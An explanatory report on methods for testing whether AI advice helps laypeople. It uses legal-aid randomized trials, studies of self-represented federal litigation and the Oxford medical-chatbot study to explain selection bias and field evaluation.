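# How to test in the field whether AI advice helps laypeople

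## What has to be measured, and why comparing users with non-users misleads

A layperson is someone with no professional training in the matter they need advice on. Most people are laypeople when they face an eviction notice, a worrying symptom or a call from a debt collector, and many cannot find or afford a professional to ask. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language) now give advice on all these matters at little or no cost. Researchers have tested the accuracy of the answers extensively, but finding out whether the people who receive them end up better off takes a different kind of study.

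That study is a field evaluation, a test on people with a real problem in the setting where they face it, judged by what happens to them. Its strongest form is the randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which kind of help to offer each person. Medicine relies on such trials to decide whether treatments work, and a few researchers have run them on legal aid.

### The same person without the AI

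The effect of AI advice on one person is the difference between what happens to that person with the AI and what would have happened to the same person, at the same time, without it. Statisticians often write these two outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0). An outcome can be any result a researcher can record for each person, such as whether a tenant still lives in the same home six months after the landlord went to court. Only one of the two outcomes occurs. If a tenant used an AI system and kept the home, that is the tenant's Y(1), and nobody can observe the Y(0).

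"Without the AI" means whatever the person would otherwise have done, such as calling a legal-aid line, asking a cousin, searching online or leaving the letter unopened. An assistant that helps more than ignoring the letter may help no more than calling the legal-aid line.

No study can recover the missing outcome for a single person, but it can estimate the average for a group. A lottery divides people who have the same problem into two groups, called arms. One arm is offered the AI and the other is not. Because the assignment is random, the arms start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. The average outcome in the arm without the offer is therefore an estimate of what the other arm's average would have been without it. Any difference in outcomes that is too large to attribute to chance is an effect of the offer.

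### From advice to benefit

To illustrate the steps, this report uses a hypothetical AI assistant for tenants served with eviction papers in an invented city. A tenant opens it on a phone, photographs the papers and describes the situation. The assistant explains what the papers mean, gives the deadline for replying to the court, drafts the reply (the "answer"), lists the evidence to bring to the hearing and gives the number of the local legal-aid office. The example is invented, but people do have hopes for this kind of tool. The New York State Bar Association article *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* quotes Sateesh Nori, who directs a housing-justice technology nonprofit and runs an eviction-defence clinic. He sees the most promise in legal processes that consist of forms and letters, and compares the technology to the invention of fire.

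For the invented assistant to save a home, five things have to go right.

1. The tenant gives the right facts. Someone who writes "I'm behind on rent and they want me out" may not think to add that the landlord accepted a part payment last week, or that the papers came nine days ago.
2. The assistant answers well. It has to apply the rules of that city's court, and it has to ask about the part payment if the tenant leaves it out.
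3. The tenant understands. A person can read a correct answer and still believe that a letter to the landlord counts as a reply to the court.
4. The tenant acts in time, which may mean a morning off work and a bus ride to the courthouse.
5. The court responds. A clerk has to accept the form, and a judge has to give the defence some weight.

Losses along this chain compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An improvement at one step can also be lost at the next. Even skilled human help sometimes makes no detectable difference to the final outcome. In a randomized trial, an offer of representation from a Harvard student law clinic had no detectable effect on whether people won their unemployment-benefit appeals.

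The usual tests of AI advice cover different parts of the chain. In a benchmark, researchers put a fixed set of questions with known answers directly to the system. This tests the second step but not the first, because whoever wrote the questions has already picked out the facts that matter. In a vignette study, participants decide about an invented case instead of their own. They have to describe the case and make sense of the reply, which can change the results a lot. In an Oxford study of medical vignettes, chatbots working alone named the right condition far more often than members of the public did with a chatbot's help. But participants in a vignette study aren't facing real rent arrears or a real hearing, and no court reads the result, so only a field evaluation covers all five steps.

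### How selection creates an effect out of nothing

The easiest evidence to find is what happened to people who chose to use AI. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes two such cases. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but found none to sue four universities that had rejected Zhong's son. The family drafted the complaints with AI and has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. In the second case, defence lawyer James Tyminski describes an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thinks the opponent could have recovered something with a lawyer.

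Neither story shows what would have happened without the AI. A person who contacts 80 lawyers is unusually persistent, and might have got as far with a library book. Collecting more stories does not solve this problem, and the example of the invented assistant shows that counting them does not either.

In an invented example, 1,000 tenants face eviction cases. Of these, 400 are organised: they open their post, keep their receipts and turn up on time. Of the organised tenants, 70% keep their homes, as do 40% of the other 600. Suppose the assistant has no effect on anybody, but organised people are more likely to try it, so 300 of the 400 use it, compared with 150 of the 600.

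| Invented tenants | Users | Users who kept their homes | Non-users | Non-users who kept their homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised (400) | 300 | 210 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Not organised (600) | 150 | 60 (40%) | 450 | 180 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 270 (60%) | 550 | 250 (45%) |

Users keep their homes in 60% of cases and non-users in about 45%. A city official who saw only the bottom row would credit the assistant with a gain of almost 15 percentage points, and all of it would be false. The gap arises because two thirds of the users are organised, against fewer than one in five of the non-users. Researchers call this selection, and it enters every comparison of this kind in the same way:

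*gap between users and non-users = effect of the AI on its users + the gap there would have been without the AI*

Here the first term is zero and the second is 14.5 points, but we can't work out either from their sum alone. If the assistant cut every user's chance of keeping their home by 10 points, users would still keep their homes more often than non-users, at 50% against 45%. Selection can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If the people in most trouble were the keenest to try it, so that 100 of the organised tenants and 450 of the others used it, the original percentages for users and non-users would swap, and a harmless assistant would seem to make people lose their homes.

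The rows for each group show the true comparison, 70% against 70% and 40% against 40%. Comparing like with like therefore solves the problem, but only for characteristics the researcher has measured. Court files record the rent owed and the hearing date, but not whether a tenant opens the post. Adjusting statistically for age, income and arrears removes only the part of the problem that those variables capture.

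Offering the assistant by lottery makes such a record unnecessary. If 500 of the same 1,000 tenants are randomly offered the assistant, each arm will contain about 200 organised tenants and 300 others, and about 52% of each arm will keep their homes. With 500 people in each arm, a gap of two or three percentage points from luck alone would be ordinary. But such gaps are as likely to favour one arm as the other, and they tend to shrink as the numbers grow. Selection consistently favours the users, and a larger sample does not correct it. Even with a million tenants, 60% of users would keep their homes, against 45% of non-users.

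### Lawsuits without lawyers in the US federal courts

Two large studies from 2026 show how much researchers can learn from real records without random assignment. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. From fiscal year 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer (a pro se or self-represented litigant). By fiscal 2025 the share was 16.8%, and the yearly number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is setting out the facts clearly, and there was hardly any in patent or securities cases.

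Case outcomes changed much less. Shah and Levy looked only at cases that ended within 180 days of filing and were filed early enough to be followed for the full 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of the self-represented cases before chatbots arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, while clear wins stayed below 1%.

AI may have helped litigants despite this result, because the people in court after 2022 are not the same people as before. Newcomers with weaker cases may have lowered the average while AI raised it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the old filers escaped dismissal. An equal number of newcomers then arrive with weaker cases, of which 30% would escape dismissal unaided, and AI raises everyone's chance by five points. The old kind of filer now escapes dismissal 45% of the time and the newcomer 35%,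 so the overall figure is still 40%. It would also be 40% if the newcomers' cases were as good as the old ones and AI did nothing. The newcomers might also not have sued at all without AI. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so more people got something and many more paid for a case that a judge threw out.

Shah and Levy compare two periods, and their case records do not show who used AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, comes closer to comparing users with non-users. Cohen-Sasson's filing figures agree with Shah and Levy's. Across some 2.8 million cases, the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. Cohen-Sasson then scored the text of 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) for three traits common in AI writing: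 sentences of even length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. The study flags a complaint as consistent with AI drafting if its combined score passes a threshold that few complaints reached before ChatGPT.

Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form, the flagged ones looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the rest. They also did worse. Cohen-Sasson reports that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, and that 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. We can learn almost nothing about wins from these data, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won about three of them.

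So the apparent users did worse on dismissals by seven and a half points, and the equation above applies to that gap as much as to the tenants' false gain. Cohen-Sasson gives three possible explanations. AI may have produced impressive prose without the specific facts that a federal judge looks for. It may have drawn in people with weaker cases, who would have lost whatever they filed. Or, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, it may have encouraged people to bring hopeless suits. Cohen-Sasson states that the study's design cannot separate these explanations. Of the flagged complaints, 79% came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the rest, which is some sign that the two groups differ.

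The dismissal figures have two further problems. First, the flag only approximates chatbot use. Some complaints filed before ChatGPT was released also score above the threshold, and a plaintiff who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint unaided would not be flagged. Second, the outcome figures cover only finished cases. Flagged complaints became more common each year, so they are newer on average, and a new case that has already finished has usually finished fast, often through an early dismissal. This alone may explain part of the gap, and Cohen-Sasson accepts that unfinished cases could distort the result.

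### What the critics add

The sharpest criticism of Shah and Levy is about whether AI caused the rise in filings at all, a step before any effect on outcomes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other forces could have caused it. Filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people in financial trouble end up in court without lawyers. In 2025, federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply, leaving individuals to bring their own cases.

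In Cohen-Sasson's data, the self-represented share was already above its long-run average in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, at 13.1%, which supports the point about an earlier rise. But in Shah and Levy's figures the share was flat, at 11.6% in fiscal 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, before it jumped to 14.5% in 2024. The retreat of federal enforcement in 2025 cannot explain that jump, though it may well have added to the further rise to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The debt argument in its simplest form fits the federal courts poorly, because people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still have played some part, since debtors do sometimes sue over credit reports or a foreclosure.

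Past recessions should help here, but sources disagree about how much self-represented filings rose around the last big one. Georgetown Law uses Shah and Levy's data to report a 42% increase between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 uses court administrators' figures to report a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013.

Georgetown's other target is the software that Shah and Levy used to look for AI-written text. They ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector, and it flagged 1 of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text, that such tools have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language, and that they miss AI text after a paraphrase. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints is a fair answer to the first objection. It is a weaker answer to the second, because the sample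 leans towards lawyers' complaints. (The Georgetown response treats all 1,600 as the work of people without lawyers, which is wrong. The 18% is a figure for federal complaints in general.)

Later work supports the worry about detectors and confirms that AI use is widespread. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported on complaints in four state courts. According to HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings that cited non-existent cases, where AI had almost certainly been used, and estimated that more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 showed signs of AI drafting.

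Shah and Levy can show that self-representation rose steeply and that AI text entered complaints over the same years. They call their paper descriptive and disclaim any causal estimate, because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at once, leaving only the past for comparison. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write of a "technology-driven increase". Georgetown can show that this phrase goes beyond the evidence, but not that debt or politics caused the rise instead, since it tests neither explanation. AI seems likely to account for a good part of the rise, given its timing and the kinds of case in which it occurred, but nobody can yet say how much. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves those courts, told Law360 that no one has established whether AI is bringing lawsuits that would otherwise not exist.

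Even less is known about tenants' cases, because evictions go through state and local courts. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but Diane Robinson, also of the National Center, says in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that administrators do not know for certain whether AI is the reason. Even knowing the reason would not show whether AI help left the people who filed better off. Finding that out requires a group of similar people who faced the same court in the same months without the same help, and existing records do not identify one. In the invented city, a lottery for access to the eviction assistant would create such a group.

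## What the randomized legal-aid experiments did and found

Researchers ran lotteries of this kind for help from lawyers long before chatbots existed. Legal-aid offices, which give free legal help to people on low incomes, turn away many of those who ask. An office can choose at random whom to help, and researchers can then use official records to follow both those offered help and those turned away. Lawyers and AI systems give different kinds of help, but an AI assistant for tenants or benefit claimants would serve much the same people in the same courts.

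In 2007 Greiner and Pattanayak began asking legal-aid offices to take part in a series of randomized trials. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) reported the first result: offers of free help from a well-regarded law clinic had no measurable effect on who won, and they slowed the cases down. As far as the two researchers knew, nobody had suspected that such an offer could work against a client. Other trials, both older and newer, found large benefits.

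### A draw for free representation

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau is a law office that Harvard Law School students run under the supervision of qualified lawyers. Its work includes representing people in the Boston area in disputes over unemployment benefits. In Massachusetts, a state official called a claims adjuster collects papers from the worker and the former employer and decides whether the worker qualifies. The losing side can appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears the case from the beginning, often in under an hour. The main question is usually why the job ended. A worker who quit has to show a good reason for leaving, and an employer who fired someone has to show a good reason for the firing.

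The trial added one step to the clinic's normal routine. A worker who wanted help called the clinic, and a student took down the facts and checked the caller's income. The student then read out a description of the study and asked for consent, which two or three of more than 200 eligible callers refused. The researchers made a random draw for each caller and told the clinic the result, usually within a day because these appeals move fast. The clinic offered free representation to callers who won the draw. A student called the others to say that the clinic could not take their case and gave them the names and numbers of other legal-aid offices. A few months later, the researchers learned from the state agency who had won each appeal, when the judge had decided it, and whether the worker had had a representative.

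Between summer 2008 and spring 2010, 207 callers entered the trial, of whom 78 received an offer and 129 did not. The split is uneven because the students wanted more cases in September than in December, so the researchers set the chance of an offer at 50% or 75% early in a semester and lowered it later, sometimes to 25%. A plain comparison would therefore have compared mostly early callers with mostly late callers. To correct for this, Greiner and Pattanayak weighted each case by the inverse of its chance of being assigned to its group. A caller who received an offer at a 25% chance counts as four people, and one who received an offer at a 75% chance counts as one and a third.

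With these weights, the two groups looked alike on everything the researchers had recorded except sex. Men made up 60% of those with an offer, compared with 46% of the rest. Correcting for this difference in several ways did not change the conclusions.

### Who won, and how long it took

Workers with an offer won 76% of their appeals, and workers without one won 72%. To test whether luck could explain the gap, the researchers assumed that each worker's result would have been the same with or without an offer. A computer then repeated the random draw 500,000 times, and about half of the repeats produced a gap at least as large as the real one (a p-value of 0.51).

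The offer may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Greiner and Pattanayak prefer the interval adjusted for the workers' recorded traits, which runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. A gain of 5 points would be worth having, but a trial of 207 people is too small to detect it reliably.

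A 2006 study of the same kind of appeal in Boston had suggested a much larger effect, with differences of 19 to 24 percentage points between workers who had a representative at the hearing and workers who had none. Greiner and Pattanayak use the contrast to show how far selection can distort such a comparison. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the offer changed whether a worker had a representative for only about half of the people who received it. More than 90% of the workers with an offer had a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer, because some of them found help elsewhere. A true benefit of 20 points from having a representative would therefore appear as a gap of about 10 points between the groups, which is just outside the narrower interval and well inside the wider one. The 2006 figures may well be inflated, but the trial alone does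 not establish that.

The evidence of delay is much stronger. From the clinic's interview to the judge's decision, cases took an average of 53.1 days with an offer and 37.3 days without. (These averages give less weight to a few very long cases. With ordinary averages the gap is about 11 days.) When the computer repeated the draw, a gap this large came up less than 1% of the time. The likely reason is that a student who takes on a case needs time to get the file, find witnesses and prepare, and so asks the judge to postpone the hearing.

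A worker wrongly refused unemployment benefits has to get by without a wage or benefits until the appeal is over. The agency then pays the arrears, so the worker loses little in total. Federal rules call for states to decide 60% of these appeals within 30 days, but Massachusetts decided only 17% that quickly in 2009, a recession year. The agency had initially refused benefits to 126 of the 207 callers, and about two thirds of them won on appeal with or without an offer. For many of them, the offer probably meant a longer wait for money they would have received anyway. The evidence for a delay is weaker in this smaller group, where the wait was 45.9 days with an offer and 37.6 without. The repeated draws alone do not rule out chance (p = 0.16), although the adjusted estimates do. The researchers knew when the judge decided each appeal, but not when the money arrived.

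The other 81 callers had won at the first stage, and the agency went on paying them while the employer appealed, so a slower case meant more weeks of benefit. The delay was also longer for this group. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomized trials of social policy, treats the delay as against the clients' interests in general, because they were seeking benefits. That fits the 126 better than the 81. Some of the 81 still had reason to want a quick decision, because the state tries to recover what it has paid if the employer wins. The judge ruled against 13 of them, and Greiner and Pattanayak roughly estimate that an offer would add a median of $1,546 to the wrongly paid benefit in such a case.

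### Why good help might change nothing

Greiner and Pattanayak reject the most obvious explanation, bad lawyering. The clinic chose its students from many applicants, experienced lawyers supervised them, and one of the judges told the researchers that the Harvard students knew their cases. This is evidence of the clinic's reputation more than a measurement of its quality. Still, few claimants in Massachusetts could have expected better representation, because the fees are too low to attract many specialists. The researchers consider three other explanations more plausible.

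One explanation is that the clinic's callers could manage without it. They had read the notice and called a law office, and the same initiative is useful at a hearing. Among workers who were not offered the clinic's help, those who had brought the appeal themselves won 65% of the time, compared with 47% across the state. Where the employer had appealed, they won 83% of the time, compared with 75%. J-PAL sorts potential clients into people who will lose with or without help, people who will win either way and people whose result depends on help. On this explanation, the clinic's telephone line brought in too many people who would win either way. But about 39% of the workers not offered the clinic's help had a representative from somewhere else, which may also account for their high win rates if representatives help. The statewide figures also include other kinds of dispute and offices outside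 Boston.

The tribunal may also have done much of a lawyer's work. The claims adjuster had collected the documents before the hearing. At the three hearings the researchers watched, the judge explained the purpose of the hearing, went through the papers and questioned every witness first. The rules against hearsay, which many people struggle with in ordinary courts, did not apply. Some judges looked at a representative's written argument only after drafting their decision, or not at all, so a good argument had little chance to change their minds.

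The disputes may have been easy enough for a layperson to handle. The clinic's cases rarely needed an expert witness and usually took no more than a few weeks to prepare. Some commentators describe unemployment appeals as fairly straightforward, but others point to intricate state law.

Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the null result arose largely because the people who called the clinic were already capable, but say that only further trials can settle the question. Those trials would have to vary one factor at a time. The clinic could take names from the agency's list of pending appeals instead of waiting for calls, and offer help to a random half. If the offer then raised the win rate, particularly among people who would never have called, the original callers were probably the reason for the null result. If the offer still made no difference, the clinic could run the same lottery at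 a tribunal where the parties have to bring their own evidence and question their own witnesses. A higher win rate among those offered help there would suggest that the type of tribunal explained the null result. To test whether the issues were too simple for help to matter, a trial would have to compare the effect of the offer in routine cases with its effect in cases that raise a difficult legal or medical question, all within a single tribunal.

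In the Harvard study, the researchers divided the cases in more than a dozen ways to look for workers whom the offer had helped, but no group showed a clear gain under both of their methods. They had hoped that education would identify the people who could cope alone, but it predicted little. After each interview, the students had also rated the caller's case and the caller's ability to assist in it, but adding those ratings did not make the results clearer. It may be hard to tell from a telephone call who needs a lawyer.

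### How far one clinic's result reaches

Some commentators took the trial to show that free legal help had hurt the people it was meant for. Legal-aid lawyers worried about such overgeneralization, especially that opponents of legal aid would use one clinic's result to argue for cutting budgets everywhere. Greiner and Pattanayak agree that the result does not support that conclusion. They say it does not even show that offers of help are useless in Massachusetts unemployment appeals, because a clinic that found its clients another way might reach people who need help more. But they object equally to the view that the trial has no bearing on anything outside the clinic, since many other legal-aid offices also wait for people to telephone, and judges in many other tribunals also lead the questioning.

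A narrower dispute arose over the workers who found help after the clinic turned them down. Greiner and Pattanayak call them "Go-Getters" and suppose that they were unusually persistent, which would make any comparison between represented and unrepresented workers misleading. Bob Sable replied in a published response that students at the clinic sometimes passed names to another Boston office, Greater Boston Legal Services, which then called the workers itself, so some of the supposed Go-Getters had done nothing. The researchers answered that the students may have passed on the most sympathetic cases, which would also bias that comparison. Neither side knows how often the students made these referrals or for which workers. The dispute does not affect the comparison between workers who received an offer of help from the clinic and those who did not.

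Greiner and Pattanayak consider their trial's most important limitation to be that it misses the effects of legal help on the system as a whole. One of the 78 workers with an offer had lost a seasonal part-time job through the worker's own fault while receiving benefits. Under its rules, the agency reduced the benefits indefinitely, as if the worker were still earning the part-time wages. The clinic took the case through the agency's appeals and into court, and the agency agreed to change the rule so that the reduction would stop when the seasonal job would have ended anyway. The trial's data include only the result and duration of that worker's case, but the new rule applies to every later claimant in the same position, including any who never had an offer. This is a spillover, an effect of helping one person on people who were not helped. Comparing two groups within the same system does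 not detect a benefit that reaches both.

### Where lawyers made a difference

Greiner and Pattanayak also reviewed dozens of earlier studies of the effects of legal representation and trusted only two, both of them randomized. The older is a 1972 study of juvenile courts in two American cities by Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum, who disguised the cities as "Gotham" and "Zenith". Young people facing a delinquency charge were randomly offered a lawyer, or not, before their first scheduled day in court. In Zenith, the court found 40% of those offered a lawyer delinquent, compared with 56% of those who were not. In Gotham, the offer made no detectable difference.

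The other is a 2001 study by Carroll Seron and colleagues in Manhattan's housing court. The researchers approached tenants in line outside the clerk's office whose landlords were suing them for unpaid rent, and a randomly chosen group was offered a lawyer. Tenants with an offer were less likely to lose by default (by failing to respond or appear). They had fewer judgments and eviction warrants against them, and more of them obtained orders for repairs and rent reductions. Their cases took about a month longer. The delay may itself benefit a tenant who is still living in the home, unlike a worker waiting for a first payment.

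In each of these trials, some people with an offer went without a lawyer and some people without an offer found one.

| Trial | Represented, with an offer | Represented, without an offer | Result (with an offer against without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston unemployment appeals | over 90% | about 39% | 76% against 72% won |
| "Gotham" juvenile court | 83% | 11% | no detectable difference |
| "Zenith" juvenile court | 82% | 39% | 40% against 56% found delinquent |
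| Manhattan housing court | 56% | 4% | fewer defaults, judgments and eviction warrants |

The offer raised the share of young people with a lawyer by 71 percentage points in Gotham and 44 in Zenith, yet only Zenith showed an effect. Null results therefore can't come only from too many people in the comparison group finding lawyers, or Gotham would have shown the clearest benefit of the four. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the difference to the courts. As Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) recount in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, procedure in Gotham was informal and centred on the judge, and judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' right to silence or objecting to hearsay, which left the lawyers with little to add.

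Studies of juvenile courts also show that selection can make help look harmful. About half of the non-randomized studies of lawyers in delinquency cases found that young people with a lawyer received harsher treatment, even after adjusting for the seriousness of the charge and earlier offences. Greiner and Pattanayak think the likely reason is that judges appointed lawyers mainly for those they already expected to lock up. In Zenith, where offers of a lawyer were randomly assigned, the offer reduced findings of delinquency.

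### Full or limited help for tenants

Two later trials in Massachusetts are the closest to the case of the invented eviction assistant. Both grew out of a Boston Bar Association project on whether people at risk of losing their homes should have a right to a lawyer. They compared full representation with limited (or "unbundled") help, in which a lawyer does part of the work and the tenant does the rest. Courts across the United States have encouraged limited help because it lets scarce lawyers help more people, but Greiner and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous quantitative test of it.

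The first of the two experiments took place mostly in a specialist Housing Court and included 184 people facing eviction. Most were tenants whose landlords accused them of not paying rent, and some were former owners of foreclosed homes or those owners' tenants. Before random assignment, everyone met a staff lawyer or attended a class of one to two hours on the eviction process. People whose landlords had already sued also got help there with their answer to the lawsuit and with the forms for demanding evidence from the landlord. Then 85 people were randomly chosen to be offered a lawyer for the whole case. If the landlord sued, the other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day", who negotiated for them in the courthouse hallway and in mediation on the day of the hearing but did not argue before the judge. People offered a lawyer for the whole case received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's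 time, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours for the others.

Seven times as much legal help made no statistically significant difference to who kept the home, how much money changed hands or the burden on the court. The two groups' averages were close on almost every measure. Just over half of the people had sought help before any lawsuit began, so Greiner and colleagues could also check whether full representation kept disputes out of court, and they saw no very large effect. With 184 cases, they could detect only large effects. They defend the small trial by arguing that lawyers are so scarce that a funder needs a large benefit to justify the more expensive service. That is reasonable for a funder choosing between two programmes, but it does not settle whether full representation saved a few homes that would have been lost with limited help.

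The second trial, in a District Court, had the opposite result. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) report in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* that about two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those who had only limited help.

In slides comparing the two trials, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy list several differences. In the District Court trial, the legal-aid office sought out tenants individually and screened them, whereas in the Housing Court trial it took whoever made contact. The District Court lawyers were "aggressive, confrontational", while the Housing Court lawyers brokered deals. A staff lawyer helped nearly all the District Court tenants with their answer and their demands for evidence, but the comparison group received no help after that. In the Housing Court trial, tenants in the comparison group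 could still have a lawyer with them on the day of the hearing.

That last difference may matter a great deal, because the Housing Court held few hearings and made few contested rulings. Of the 137 disputes that became lawsuits, only seven had a hearing with evidence, and judges made an average of one contested ruling for every four cases. The parties settled nearly everything else by agreement, often in the hallway or in mediation, where the lawyer for the day was available. The 1.7 hours may therefore have covered the part of the case that decided the outcome. Only one person in this trial lost a case without ever having appeared, so a full lawyer had almost no defaults to prevent, whereas fewer defaults were one of the main gains in Manhattan. The lawyers' style, the way the office found its clients and the court itself also differed between the two Massachusetts trials, and two trials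 are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### Divorce papers and debt-collection letters

The largest effect came from a later trial in Philadelphia, on which Greiner also worked. Researchers randomly assigned 311 people on low incomes who wanted a divorce to have either access to a volunteer lawyer or only minimal help. Three years later, 46% of those with access to a lawyer were divorced, compared with 9% of those with minimal help.

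Even when a divorce is legally simple or both spouses want it, it has to go through a court, and the person seeking it must start the case and see it through every stage. In Philadelphia, most people without a lawyer never finished their divorce, and more than half of those with access to one had not finished within three years. In a Massachusetts unemployment appeal, by contrast, an official gathers the papers and the judge asks the questions.

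Greiner also took part in a trial in Boston that used letters instead of lawyers. Companies that collect consumer debts sue large numbers of people, many of whom never respond and so lose by default. The researchers mailed a random selection of these people letters that encouraged and helped them to take part in their own cases, which roughly doubled participation. Of all these trials, this one most resembles a test of software that explains a court paper and tells the reader what to do next, and it suggests that written help alone can get people to act. But participation is only a proxy, easier to measure than the outcome that matters, because a person who answers the lawsuit can still lose it and owe the money.

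### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the procedure accounts for much of the pattern. In Boston, 72% of the workers who were not offered help won their appeals, so help could not have raised the win rate by more than 28 points. In Philadelphia, 91% of the comparison group were still without a divorce after three years, which left far more room for a lawyer to make a difference. In Gotham, lawyers made no difference because of how the judges ran the court, so the null result there does not show that young people could cope alone. A null result can occur because a tribunal is easy to use or because it disregards help, and researchers can tell which only by checking how the comparison group fared and what happens in the hearing room.

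The results also depend on who seeks help, though perhaps less than the Harvard trial alone suggests. The Manhattan tenants had already made it to the courthouse, and the people in Philadelphia had sought a divorce lawyer. Both groups were probably more capable than average, yet both benefited. Persistence may be enough for a one-hour hearing with a helpful judge but not for a lawsuit against a landlord's lawyer. An eviction assistant that tenants must find themselves would first reach the organised ones, as the Harvard clinic probably did. A letter to every tenant sued by a landlord would also reach some who leave their post unopened for weeks.

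The most important point for the invented assistant may be what the comparison group receives. Both groups in the Massachusetts eviction trials already had much of the help it gives, such as drafting the answer, so those trials measured what a full lawyer adds to that help, not the effect of the help itself. The Housing Court result is encouraging for a city that pairs the assistant with a lawyer on the day of the hearing, since that combination might do about as well as full representation at a fraction of the cost. The District Court result is a reason for caution about offering the assistant alone, because about two thirds of the tenants there who had only help with their forms lost their homes.

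## Testing people together with the AI before going into the field

Field trials are slow. The Harvard clinic took almost two years to enrol 207 callers. A city that tested an eviction assistant for as long might then find that tenants had never told the assistant the facts it needed. A vignette study can reveal such a problem in a few weeks. The most informative one so far is the Oxford study of medical chatbots.

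### Who enters the case

Testers of medical software usually type in the test cases themselves. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes a 2015 study that was the first to systematically test symptom checkers, which are apps that ask about symptoms and suggest where to seek care. The researchers took 45 written cases from textbooks and other sources, and two physicians decided the right level of care for each. One person then entered every case into the apps. Most later studies have used the same procedure.

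A person with a bad headache has no written case to copy from, and may not know that it matters how suddenly the pain began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a layperson's complaint and a ready-made test case the "preformulation gap". The accuracy lost when laypeople use a system varies a great deal from case to case, so a developer can't correct the system's score by subtracting a fixed share.

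### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about a hypothetical illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged their lists.

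Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. In three arms, participants had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies), and had to use it at least once per scenario. People in the control arm could use any source they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 answers per arm and counted the named conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

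When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and named a relevant condition clearly more often, in 47% of cases according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Control participants were also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

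Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. With 600 answers per arm, chance alone can shift the difference between arms by five or six percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or harmed slightly.

Part of the 60-point gap on conditions between the models alone and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level-of-care question allowed only one answer from both models and users, and there the gap was about 12 points. For Llama 3, which had the lowest score alone, that smaller gap could be due to chance. But the scoring rule cannot explain why people with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than people with a search engine.

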